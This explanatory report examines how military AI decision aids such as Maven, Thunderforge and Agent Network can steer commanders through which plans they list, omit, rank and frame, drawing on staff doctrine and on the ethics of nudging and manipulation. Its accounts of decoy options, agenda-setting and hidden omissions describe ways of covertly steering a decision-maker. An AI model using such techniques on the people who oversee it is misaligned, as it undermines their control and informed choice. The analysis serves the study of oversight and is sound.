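# How AI decision aids can shape military commanders' choices through options, defaults, framing and anchors

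## How commanders are given options, and where AI now comes in

An AI decision-support system (decision aid) is software that uses AI to give a person assessments, options or recommendations, and leaves the formal decision to that person. Armed forces now use decision aids to sort intelligence, nominate targets, and draft and compare plans. A commander who chooses from a decision aid's list of options depends on which options it includes, which one it recommends, and how it describes the likely results.

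That dependence is much older than AI. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, point out that no commander can keep up with shifting intelligence, the state of friendly forces, the terrain and supply limits while having to make one decision after another. Armies therefore divide the work among a staff of officers, organized into sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics. Each section tracks part of the situation and passes its judgments up.

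### From a mission to a shortlist

The US Army plans in seven steps, which it calls the military decision-making process. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, tests them, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one, and writes the orders. A course of action is a candidate plan for carrying out the mission, which the commander can choose or reject. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a handbook for staff officers, gives the details of each step. The Army has since published a separate manual on planning, according to its *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

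During mission analysis, the staff defines the problem by working out what the higher headquarters wants, what is fact and what is assumption, which forces are available, and what the enemy will probably do. The commander approves a problem statement and a mission statement. The staff also writes one or more enemy courses of action and later tests its own plans against them.

The commander, the chief of staff or the lead planner can first say how many courses of action to develop and of what type. When time is short, the commander may cut the number or dictate the options. Planners then compare their own combat power with the enemy's and identify the decisive operation, the action that directly accomplishes the mission. They assign forces to it first and work backwards to the supporting tasks. Minimum force ratios from past wars, such as three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack,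 give them a starting point. If the commander's guidance is vague, planners can list every standard task and form of manoeuvre and keep the ones that terrain, enemy and available forces allow.

Even how a staff divides the work affects the plans it produces. Separate teams that each develop one plan finish sooner, but they differ in expertise and do not know what the others are doing. Having the whole staff develop the plans one after another avoids these problems but takes much longer.

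Each draft must then pass five tests. It has to be:

- feasible, meaning that the force can do it with the time, space and resources it is likely to have;
- acceptable, meaning that the likely gains justify the likely costs, casualties among them;
- suitable, meaning that it accomplishes the mission and follows the commander's guidance;
- distinguishable, meaning that it differs enough from the other plans to be a real alternative;
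- complete, meaning that it answers who, what, when, where, why and, in outline, how.

NATO's current *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) contains nearly the same list, though it calls distinguishability "exclusivity" and pairs completeness with adherence to allied doctrine. NATO planners must fix or reject any plan that fails a test, and rejected plans do not go to the commander. The option set, meaning the courses of action shown to the commander, is therefore what remains after other people have filtered a larger number. As a check, planners brief the commander on their tentative plans before working them out in detail, and the commander can then remove, change or add plans.

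US joint doctrine, which covers operations by several services together, also requires a choice of options. Under the 2017 revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, combatant commands must supply multiple feasible options for decisions by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense. These commands are the large headquarters that run operations for a region or a function. A staff can still pad the list with straw men, which are plans it expects the commander to reject.

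Officers wargame the surviving plans by playing out each one against an opponent. Members of the intelligence section play the enemy commander. Other officers play the friendly units and check that the moves are physically possible, for instance that a column can keep up its planned speed over broken ground. In NATO's version, the staff ideally tests every plan against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy course of action. NATO asks for wargaming "whenever time permits" and warns that the results show risks and opportunities but neither validate nor invalidate a plan.

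### The decision matrix and the briefing

To compare the plans, the staff proposes criteria, such as speed, expected casualties or demand for supplies, and the commander approves them. The Army handbook recommends a decision matrix, a table in which planners score every plan on every criterion and add up the scores. Planners can score each plan with a plus or minus, or with a value from 1 to 10, where 1 is best and the lowest total wins. They can also convert raw figures to a scale on which the best plan on a criterion gets 100, the worst gets 0 and the rest fall in proportion. If the commander cares more about one criterion than another, planners multiply its scores by a weight. NATO lets the commander pick the method.

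A single weight can decide the result. An invented example has two plans, a direct attack by road (A) and a night river crossing (B), scored on the 1-to-10 scale where the lowest total wins.

| Criterion | A, equal weights | B, equal weights | A, casualties ×2 | B, casualties ×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Casualties | 6 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Supplies | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **11** | **13** | **17** | **16** |

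With equal weights, the road attack (A) wins with the lower total, 11 to 13. Doubling the weight on casualties makes the river crossing (B) win, 16 to 17, although no fact about either plan has changed. For any weight *w* on casualties, A totals 5 + 6*w* and B totals 10 + 3*w*, so the winner switches at a weight of about 1.67. A commander who sees only the bottom row cannot tell how close that point is. Weighting is also not a trivial skill. In April 2016 the U.S. Army issued a change to its staff manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), in part to correct errors in how to weight criteria.

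The choice of scale matters as well. By the handbook's own account, adding up values from 1 to 10 can make one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty. The 0-to-100 scale captures differences better, but every score on it depends on which other plans are in the table. Suppose that plan A takes 10 hours, incurs 60 casualties and uses 300 tonnes of supplies, while plan B takes 20 hours, incurs 30 casualties and uses 250 tonnes. With only these two in the table, A gets 100 for speed and 0 for casualties and supplies, B gets the reverse, and B wins by 200 to 100. Now add a plan C that takes 12 hours, incurs 130 casualties and uses 500 tonnes. Nobody would pick C, because it is worse than A on every count, but it stretches the scales for casualties and supplies. A now earns 70 and 80 points on them and beats B by 250 to 200.

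Numbers can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) gives the example of the body count, which the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated it to please their superiors, and it did not measure the enemy's determination. In a later study, only 2 percent of American commanders thought it was an effective measure. The Army handbook accordingly treats the matrix as a starting point for a conversation, in which staff officers should remind the commander how they defined each criterion and show the raw figures beside the scores.

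The staff then chooses the plan it prefers and presents it in a decision briefing. A recommendation is an option marked as the one the adviser thinks best, and both US and NATO procedures call for one. Whether marking an option this way draws commanders towards it has to be tested by experiment. If the staff cannot agree, the chief of staff or the executive officer decides which plan to recommend, and the staff should tell the commander about any serious disagreement. The briefing covers the assumptions behind each plan, the wargame results, the comparison of the plans and the recommendation.

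The commander does not have to follow the staff's recommendation. Under NATO doctrine, the commander may accept a plan in full, accept it with changes, merge two or more plans, or order a new one, drawing on personal experience and judgement as well as the staff's advice. The American rules allow the same freedom. But if the commander rejects every plan, the staff must return to development, and the time this takes is a reason to work with the plans already offered.

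### Systems that rank targets and systems that draft plans

Decision aids can enter this sequence at almost any point. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds possible uses wherever people repeatedly gather large amounts of mixed data, interpret them, decide and act. In its case studies, on ammunition supply and the daily scheduling of air missions, the main obstacle was access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and home-made spreadsheets. Poor access also affects the options, since an aid can build them only from the data it receives.

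For a commander, the most important difference is between aids that rank targets and aids that draft plans. A target-ranking system produces a queue of targets that people approve or refuse one at a time. It influences their decisions through which targets enter the queue, the order they appear in, and how long a reviewer has for each. A planning system produces a few alternatives, so it influences a commander in the same ways a staff does, through the options it generates, the criteria and scores used to compare them, and the recommendation.

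The Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software, is best known for ranking targets. CSET cites a demonstration in which 20 people from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The system has spread well beyond that corps. The Pentagon's AI chief said that by September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate tools for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

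Maven's best-known use came in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets, with Anthropic's model Claude as an added layer of reasoning. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. The first figure averages about one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because reviewers work in parallel and planners had probably prepared many of the strikes before the war. The details of Maven's role come largely from the press. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad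 Cooper, who heads US Central Command, praised the command's AI tools in March without naming any.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites press accounts that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is not known whether Maven contributed to the error. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each strike. He added that a design flaw can do outsized damage when machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

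In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, gave Scale AI the prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning system with Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as its first users. The unit wanted software that could summarise planning documents, draft operation plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and set out the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). Those functions cover most of what a staff does between mission analysis and the decision briefing. Indo-Pacific Command later planned to try the system in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, an official there said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36%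 Faster* advertises a 36 percent cut in planning time, but this is the vendor's own figure and doesn't show whether the plans were any better.

### The Nellis sprint

The most cited comparison between machine and human planners comes from a 2025 US Air Force experiment at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis in Las Vegas. Six industry teams and one in-house team built tools, which American, Canadian and British operators used in a simulated battle. The problems, such as how to route a bomber and its supporting aircraft to a target or where to move aircraft among bases, were narrower than a campaign plan. According to the Air Force results Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's output was viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options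 met that standard.

Richards and Arrington caution that the 97 percent tool came from a single vendor, which had cleaned the data and translated the narrative material before the software was given the problem. They also caution that the exercise was a two-week sprint, far from deployment in a working headquarters. The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best machine against typical human performance. The simulation could not fully model weather, so people entered its effects by hand. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the humans a starting point.

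The percentages measure viability, which here means roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. This is close to the feasibility test in staff procedure. A tool could score 97 percent and still offer five versions of one idea, or leave out the plan that an experienced officer would have liked best. In one case from an earlier sprint in the same series, the Department of War reported, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. An operator seeing the list of recommendations would have had no obvious way to know which version of the algorithm had produced it.

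### Agent Network and the commander's final say

Agent Network, which the Department of War launched in June 2026, combines intelligence, targeting and the presentation of options in one system. Its AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The system builds on the Palantir technology behind Maven, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. The department did not explain in its announcement how many options a commander sees, how the agents choose them, or whether they mark one as preferred.

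The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Cooper said of the Iran campaign that humans would always decide what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. Vice President J.D. Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that military personnel must keep the final say on targets, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*.

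These assurances concern the last step of the sequence. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the Nellis work, was more specific about the earlier steps when he spoke to AFCEA, a military communications association. He said that a "human in the loop" takes part in building the decision, whereas a "human on the loop" makes some final decisions after the computer has made all the recommendations and done the triage, prioritising and sequencing. Both arrangements satisfy a promise that a human decides. Under the second, however, the commander receives a finished list without first approving the criteria or rejecting a tentative plan, both of which staff procedure provides for.

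Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a similar objection. They said human approval may not be enough to guarantee control, because AI is taking on more of the work of identifying and recommending targets while people have less and less time to step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

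## What it means to steer a decision without overriding it

A commander's choice from a list depends on what the commander knows or has heard about the situation and the plans, which options are listed, and how they are presented. Presentation covers the order of the list, its wording, the units and totals it uses, and any mark of preference. Steering means changing what a person chooses by selecting or presenting options in a particular way, without removing the power to choose otherwise. Choice architecture is a related term for selecting, arranging and describing options for someone who has to choose, whether or not this changes the outcome.

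If c(F, S, P) stands for the choice a commander makes given facts F, option set S and presentation P, steering can take two forms:

- Presentation steers when c(F, S, P) ≠ c(F, S, P′). The facts and options are the same, but showing them differently produces a different choice.
- Selection steers when c(F, S, P) ≠ c(F, S ∪ {x}, P), where x is a feasible plan that someone left out.

Suppose a slide compares a road attack with a river crossing in a table. If the commander would pick the road attack when the table lists speed first, but the river crossing when it lists casualties first, with the same figures both times, the presentation has steered the choice. The staff can also steer the choice through the options they select, for example by leaving out a feasible air landing that the commander would have preferred to both.

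If a commander gives each plan a value that doesn't depend on the other plans listed, leaving a plan out changes the decision only if that plan would have won. On the Army handbook's 0-to-100 scale, however, adding a plan that nobody would pick can reverse the ranking of the other two.

Both definitions compare the choice someone made with a hypothetical one, so a single decision can't show whether steering took place. Experimenters address this by giving different versions of a problem to comparable groups. Neither definition requires intent, so an officer who sorts a table by speed out of habit can steer as much as one who wants a favourite plan approved. Likewise, a badly built decision aid can steer as much as one with aims of its own.

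Military writers already treat this sort of influence as a form of power, though mostly over opponents. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that power increasingly comes from "the capacity to structure choice". He describes AI that filters information and sequences options to narrow an adversary's responses. A decision aid also does this filtering and sequencing for the commander who uses it.

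### Invariance as the benchmark

The usual benchmark for judging a change of presentation is invariance. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, a 1986 report by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman for the US Office of Naval Research, defines invariance to mean that different representations of the same problem should yield the same preference. Two descriptions represent the same problem if the chooser would, on reflection, consider them equivalent, and they should lead to the same choice even when the chooser doesn't reflect.

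People often violate the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. In one study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and the period just after it, while others read that 10 die. The later survival and mortality figures were also equivalent. Eighteen percent of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read the mortality figures.

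In another example, people faced two decisions at once, and most made a plain mistake. In the first, 84 percent preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of $1,000. In the second, 87 percent preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Yet 73 percent picked the worse pair and 3 percent the better one. When the choices were already combined, everyone picked the better pair. A commander who approves linked actions one at a time could make the same kind of error, because each may look sensible alone.

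Tversky and Kahneman explain such failures by comparing choice with vision. People still see a white circle as white and circular from a sharp angle in dim light, but they do not automatically convert different descriptions of a choice into a standard form.

Invariance can show that people's choices are inconsistent, but usually not which choice is right. The lung cancer figures, for example, do not show whether 18 percent or 44 percent is closer to what people "really" want. The gambles are an exception, because one pair is better than the other whatever a person's attitude to risk. Invariance also does not cover the selection of options, because a list of three plans and a list of four are not two descriptions of the same problem.

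### Overriding, lying, persuasion and automation bias

A decision aid overrides a commander if it acts without approval or makes refusal impossible, whereas steering leaves the commander able to refuse. The distinction is less clear when the aid lists one workable plan and two obviously unworkable ones. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines coercion as constraining a person's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. Such a list comes close to that. The commander can still order a new plan, but must first suspect that a better one exists.

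Lying adds false facts, whereas steering can work entirely with true ones. Both descriptions of the lung cancer treatments were accurate.

Rational persuasion changes a choice by giving the person evidence and arguments to examine. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define rationally persuasive AI output as output likely to change beliefs or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They concede that rational persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation in practice, because the same conversation often contains both. They also note that honest persuasion can do harm when information is missing, as when someone gives a child a nutritious meal without knowing about an allergy.

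Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output, including when other evidence contradicts it. It depends on the source of the advice, while steering depends on which options the aid lists and how it presents them. An experiment could separate the two by giving two groups the same list and telling only one that a machine produced it. A commander who distrusts software would be safe from automation bias but could still react differently to "10 die" and "90 live". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists framing effects and automation bias as separate concerns about military decision aids. Steering and automation bias can also reinforce each other, since a commander who trusts the machine too much is less likely to ask what it left out.

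### When a nudge becomes manipulation

Much of the thinking about steering comes from a debate over public policy. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argued that governments and employers should steer people towards choices that make them better off, while leaving them free to decline. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Sunstein and Thaler later called such influences nudges. Unlike an employee's pension choice, a commander's decision largely affects soldiers and civilians, so whether a nudge helps a commander depends on the mission and the law as well as on what the commander would like.

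Critics accept that nudges leave the options open but object to how they work. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), distinguish freedom, which concerns the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, which concerns how far people control their own evaluation and deliberation. They argue that a push that does not take the form of rational persuasion leaves freedom almost untouched but reduces autonomy.

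Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation. Susser and colleagues define it as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. On this view, placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, but printing a nutrition label is not.

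Sunstein's later paper, *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), uses a different test, under which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, and Sunstein deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open.

The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The mistake can be either a faulty state of mind or a choice made through weakness of will. In earlier work, he counted false beliefs, inappropriate emotions and too much attention to a minor consideration as faults.

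Covertness is the most disputed condition, since nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are visible and most people still call them manipulative. Requiring intention is also a problem, particularly for software. Michael Klenk, whose work the encyclopedia also covers, replaces intention with negligence: a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A developer who adjusted a decision aid's wording until commanders approved more plans, and never checked whether the wording informed them, would count as a manipulator on Klenk's account even if the developer didn't favor any particular plan.

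Calling an influence manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein (2016) distinguishes between what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it might be justified anyway. Susser and colleagues also allow that a benefit can outweigh the harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, questions the harm itself. It argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so any claim of lost autonomy needs empirical evidence.

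### Four hard cases

An honest recommendation with its reasons attached is not manipulation under any of these definitions, because it is open, it gives the commander something to think about, and the adviser believes it. It can still steer the commander's decision. A competent adviser's preference is evidence that the plan is good, so part of the recommendation's influence is legitimate. Steering is any influence it has beyond what that evidence justifies.

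A staff with an hour to prepare might have twelve feasible plans and brief the commander on three. If the commander would have preferred one of the other nine, the selection has steered the choice. Susser and colleagues' definition applies only if the staff meant to influence the result and concealed the cut. Under Klenk's account, the test is whether the staff cared about cutting the list in a way that reflected the commander's reasons. If the commander has no time to read all twelve plans, the staff could still disclose the cut in a few seconds by saying that it dropped six for lack of fuel and three for lack of bridging equipment.

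A true statistic chosen for its effect is harder to classify. A planner might correctly report that a favoured plan halves expected casualties, but not mention that it takes twice as long. The formal definitions above do not quite fit this case, because the planner has changed which facts the commander has. It can still reasonably be called steering, since the planner selects facts about a plan much as a staff selects plans. Sunstein generally does not count "just providing the facts" as manipulation, but he makes an exception for a disclosure that fixes attention on one aspect of many. His example is a compulsory label for genetically modified food, which may alarm shoppers without objective reason. On Noggle's account, the planner's statistic would be manipulation if it led the commander to give casualties more attention than they deserved. It meets El-Sayed and colleagues' description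 of rational persuasion, because it is a relevant fact, and may also meet their description of manipulation, because it may exploit a bias. If the next slide gives the plan's duration, the case for calling the planner's influence covert is much weaker.

In the last case, the commander asks for only one plan, which American procedure allows. The staff's influence is greatest here because the commander may approve whatever it brings, but the commander knows this and has authorised it. Sunstein and Thaler argue that forcing a choice on people who choose not to choose would itself be paternalistic. Sunstein adds that, for those who object to manipulation as a lack of respect, a central question is whether the chooser consented. A commander who asks for one plan has consented to the staff's selection, but not to a misleading description of the plan or to undisclosed criteria.

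### The argument that no list is neutral

Defenders of nudging often reply that steering is unavoidable. Applied to a commander's list, the argument runs as follows:

1. There are more feasible plans than a commander can consider, so someone or something must leave most of them out.
2. The plans that remain need an order, a wording and a set of figures. Even a doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to give one of them first.
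3. Selection and presentation affect choices.
4. Behind the choice there is often no settled preference that a well-made list would simply reveal.
5. Therefore whoever prepares the list influences the choice, whatever they intend.

Sunstein and Thaler use the example of a cafeteria whose customers take more of the food that comes early in the line. The director could arrange the dishes to make customers better off, to make them as obese as possible, or to match what they would choose on their own, or could arrange them at random. The director can't stay neutral by matching customers' choices if the order of the dishes determines what they take, because they then have no independent choice to match.

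The claim about unsettled preferences holds only within a range. Sunstein and Thaler accept that no framing would get people to save 99 percent of their income. Likewise, a commander who sees that one plan is clearly best on every criterion will probably pick it from any list that contains it, in which case the presentation has not steered the choice. The argument therefore shows only that nobody can guarantee a neutral list, not that every list steers. The risk of steering is greatest when the plans are close in merit. Putting them in random order doesn't help with omitted plans, and the order may still influence each decision. But it favours no particular plan, so its effects should roughly cancel out over many decisions.

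Some influence may be unavoidable, but that does not make deliberate influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded subway who cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, and uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping must be permissible where nobody can avoid it, but hold that calculated shaping still "imposes the will of one agent on another". *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen 2022) sets out the same objection, that intentional shaping is avoidable even if choice architecture in general is not. A critic in the online magazine Cato Unbound accused Sunstein and Thaler of using a frame themselves, by presenting paternalism as inevitable and relying on readers to accept that description.

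### Judging influence by direction, openness and reversibility

A more promising reply is that people can still judge an unavoidable influence by asking which way it pushes, whether the commander can see it, and whether the commander can undo its effect.

Judging whether an aid steers a commander in the right direction requires a standard. Thaler and Sunstein use the choices people would make with full information, unlimited mental ability and no lack of willpower. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this standard conflicts with behavioural economics, which finds that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives. Armies are somewhat better placed, because a commander approves criteria before the staff compares the plans, and the higher headquarters and the law set further limits. If the commander has made limiting casualties the top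 criterion, an aid that keeps placing plans with heavier casualties first is steering in the wrong direction. But when a small change in one weight reverses the result, the criteria do not establish which direction is right. Some interventions avoid the problem by favouring no option, such as Hausman and Welch's example of a cooling-off period, which gives people time to reconsider.

Openness addresses the covertness that Susser and colleagues object to. They argue that people who know about an influence can take it into account like any other. This is more plausible when an aid discloses that it has left out a plan, which the commander can then ask for, than when a description has already made an impression. Disclosure also does not reduce the adviser's power. *Power to nudge* sets out an objection from "alien control", meaning power over choosers that they do not control. A commander who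 can see how an aid ranks plans but cannot change the ranking, or have anyone else change it, is still subject to that kind of power.

The comparison with cafeterias and pensions is weakest on reversibility. In its most cautious forms, Sunstein and Thaler's approach lets people depart from the planner's preferred option with almost no trouble. A commander who rejects every plan loses time, perhaps while the enemy is moving. Software that drafts new plans in seconds could greatly shorten that delay. It would not help after a strike, and before one, a commander is unlikely to ask for another list without some reason to doubt the first.

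## Which options are shown and which are left out

A commander can compare the plans on a list, question their figures and reject the one the staff recommends, but this does not recover a feasible plan that was dropped before the list arrived. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) uses the title phrase for cases where AI causes this loss because software determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command.

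### Why doubting the list does not bring back a missing plan

In the triage trap, the software shows one "best" target, and the commander can only approve or refuse it. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the better target is also on the screen. Talbert cites the Patriot missile crews of 2003, who trusted an automatic threat classification over contrary human observations and helped cause two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Their error was automation bias rather than a triage trap, because they had the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight.

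The difference matters for the remedy. The total loss from a poor choice has two parts:

loss = (best feasible plan − best plan shown) + (best plan shown − plan chosen)

Suppose that, on the commander's own criteria, an air landing is worth 90 points, a river crossing 75 and a road attack 60. The decision aid leaves out the air landing and recommends the road attack. A commander who trusts the aid loses 30 points compared with the air landing. A sceptical commander who checks the figures chooses the river crossing and loses 15. Comparing the river crossing and the road attack more carefully would not recover those 15 points, because the best option is not shown.

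Being sceptical of the list as a whole can still help, but only if the commander has time and a second source that includes the missing options. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show alternatives, whether or not the commander suspects that any are missing.

An AI system can hide an option without malfunctioning, as happened in a training exercise. Talbert was on the red team, which plays the enemy. The team's AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance feeds when an opposing role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and lightly disguised. The posture and disguise did not fit the patterns the model had learned, so the system ranked that feed below others with more confident matches. Nothing in the ranked feeds would have prompted a search. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that the person had left, and then recognised an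 uneven walk.

An enemy can also learn what a system ranks low. As an illustration, Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which dummy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from the real forces. Talbert does not estimate how often useful options disappear in this way.

### How much power a single offer gives

A commander who knows exactly which options were left out can still end up approving a plan far from the one they wanted. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard explanation, based on local referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed in advance by law, such as last year's budget or zero. The official wants to spend as much as possible,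 and voters cannot hold out for the budget they like best because only the official can propose one.

The same reasoning applies to a commander and a staff. Suppose a commander wants to send 20,000 troops and dislikes misses equally in both directions, so that 15,000 is as bad as 25,000. The staff wants to send as many as it can and presents a single plan. If the commander rejects it, no troops go. With *x* as the number of troops in thousands, the commander's valuation is

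u(*x*) = −|*x* − 20|

If the commander rejects the offer, *x* stays at 0, which is worth −20. The commander therefore accepts any offer with |*x* − 20| ≤ 20, or anything up to 40,000. A staff that knows this offers 40,000, or slightly less to avoid a tie, and gets about twice the force the commander wanted.

More generally, if the commander's ideal is *b* and the fallback is a smaller number *r*, the largest acceptable offer is 2*b* − *r*. For an ideal of 20,000:

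| Troops sent if the commander says no | Largest offer the commander accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 15,000 | 25,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 |

Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that a worse fallback gives the agenda setter more power. They illustrate it with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one. A standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new bridge that every voter considers too expensive.

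Like the bad bridge, an emergency makes doing nothing worse, so a commander will accept a larger force. If sending nobody would mean losing a city, and the commander considers that as bad as missing the ideal force by 30,000, the most the commander would accept rises from 40,000 to 50,000. Without the emergency, a commander who minds each surplus soldier twice as much as each missing one would accept no more than 30,000, even if the alternative were sending nobody.

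The model covers only a single vote, assumes that the agenda setter knows the voters' preferences exactly and leaves out uncertainty. (*Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) went on to consider uncertain turnout and a series of votes.) The biggest difference for military use is that a commander can order another plan. Suppose the commander expects a new round of planning to produce the 20,000-troop plan, but considers the delay as bad as a plan that misses by 5,000 troops. The commander will then refuse anything above 25,000. The staff has the most power when time is short, because the delay from asking for another plan then does the most harm.

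Romer and Rosenthal's voters know what the ballot leaves out and lack only someone else to propose it, whereas Talbert's commander doesn't know that anything is missing. If a decision aid is a headquarters' only source of plans, the commander could be unaware that options are missing and also have no one else to propose them.

If a staff wants 40,000 troops, listing a 25,000-troop plan beside its own would defeat its purpose, because the commander would choose the smaller one. In the model, adding an 80,000-troop plan wouldn't change the choice, because the commander likes that plan even less than the 40,000-troop one. In experiments, though, adding an option that few people want sometimes changes the choice between the others.

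### How an unwanted option can help another

A decoy is an option that people are unlikely to choose but that makes another option more attractive. In an invented example, a commander has two serious plans, a raid and an assault, and two other options that could be added.

| Plan | Chance of success | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Raid | 60% | 10 |
| Assault | 85% | 40 |
| Clumsy assault | 80% | 45 |
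| All-out assault | 95% | 90 |

Choosing between the raid and the assault is hard because the assault is 25 percentage points more likely to succeed but would cause 30 more deaths. The clumsy assault is less likely to succeed than the assault and would cause more deaths, so nobody should pick it. It would also cause more deaths than the raid, but it is more likely to succeed. The attraction effect occurs if adding the clumsy assault leads more commanders to choose the original assault.

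The all-out assault has the best chance of success but would bring very heavy losses, and some commanders might reasonably want it. Including it makes the ordinary assault the middle option. The compromise effect occurs if more commanders choose the ordinary assault because it is now in the middle.

Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* explains both effects by proposing that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option with the best reasons behind it. Adding the clumsy assault gives commanders a reason to choose the original assault, which is better on both counts. Adding the all-out assault gives them a different reason, because the original assault is then the middle option. Neither addition gives them a comparable reason to choose the raid. If Simonson is right, commanders who must justify their decisions to a higher headquarters may be especially susceptible to decoys, though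 that is an inference from studies of shoppers.

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) discusses two further explanations, both of which depend on numbers. One is a contrast between trade-offs. Moving from the raid to the assault adds 1.2 deaths per percentage point of success, while moving from the assault to the all-out assault adds 5, so the assault looks better by comparison. The other is that a wider range makes the same gap look smaller. With only the raid and the assault on the list, the 30-death gap between them is the whole range. With the all-out assault added, deaths run from 10 to 90, and the gap is only three-eighths of the range. The Army handbook's 0-to-100 scale builds this second distortion into the scores.

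It is sometimes reasonable for a commander to change their mind after seeing an extra option. They might learn from the all-out assault option that even overwhelming force leaves a 5 percent risk of failure. They would usually learn less from the clumsy assault option.

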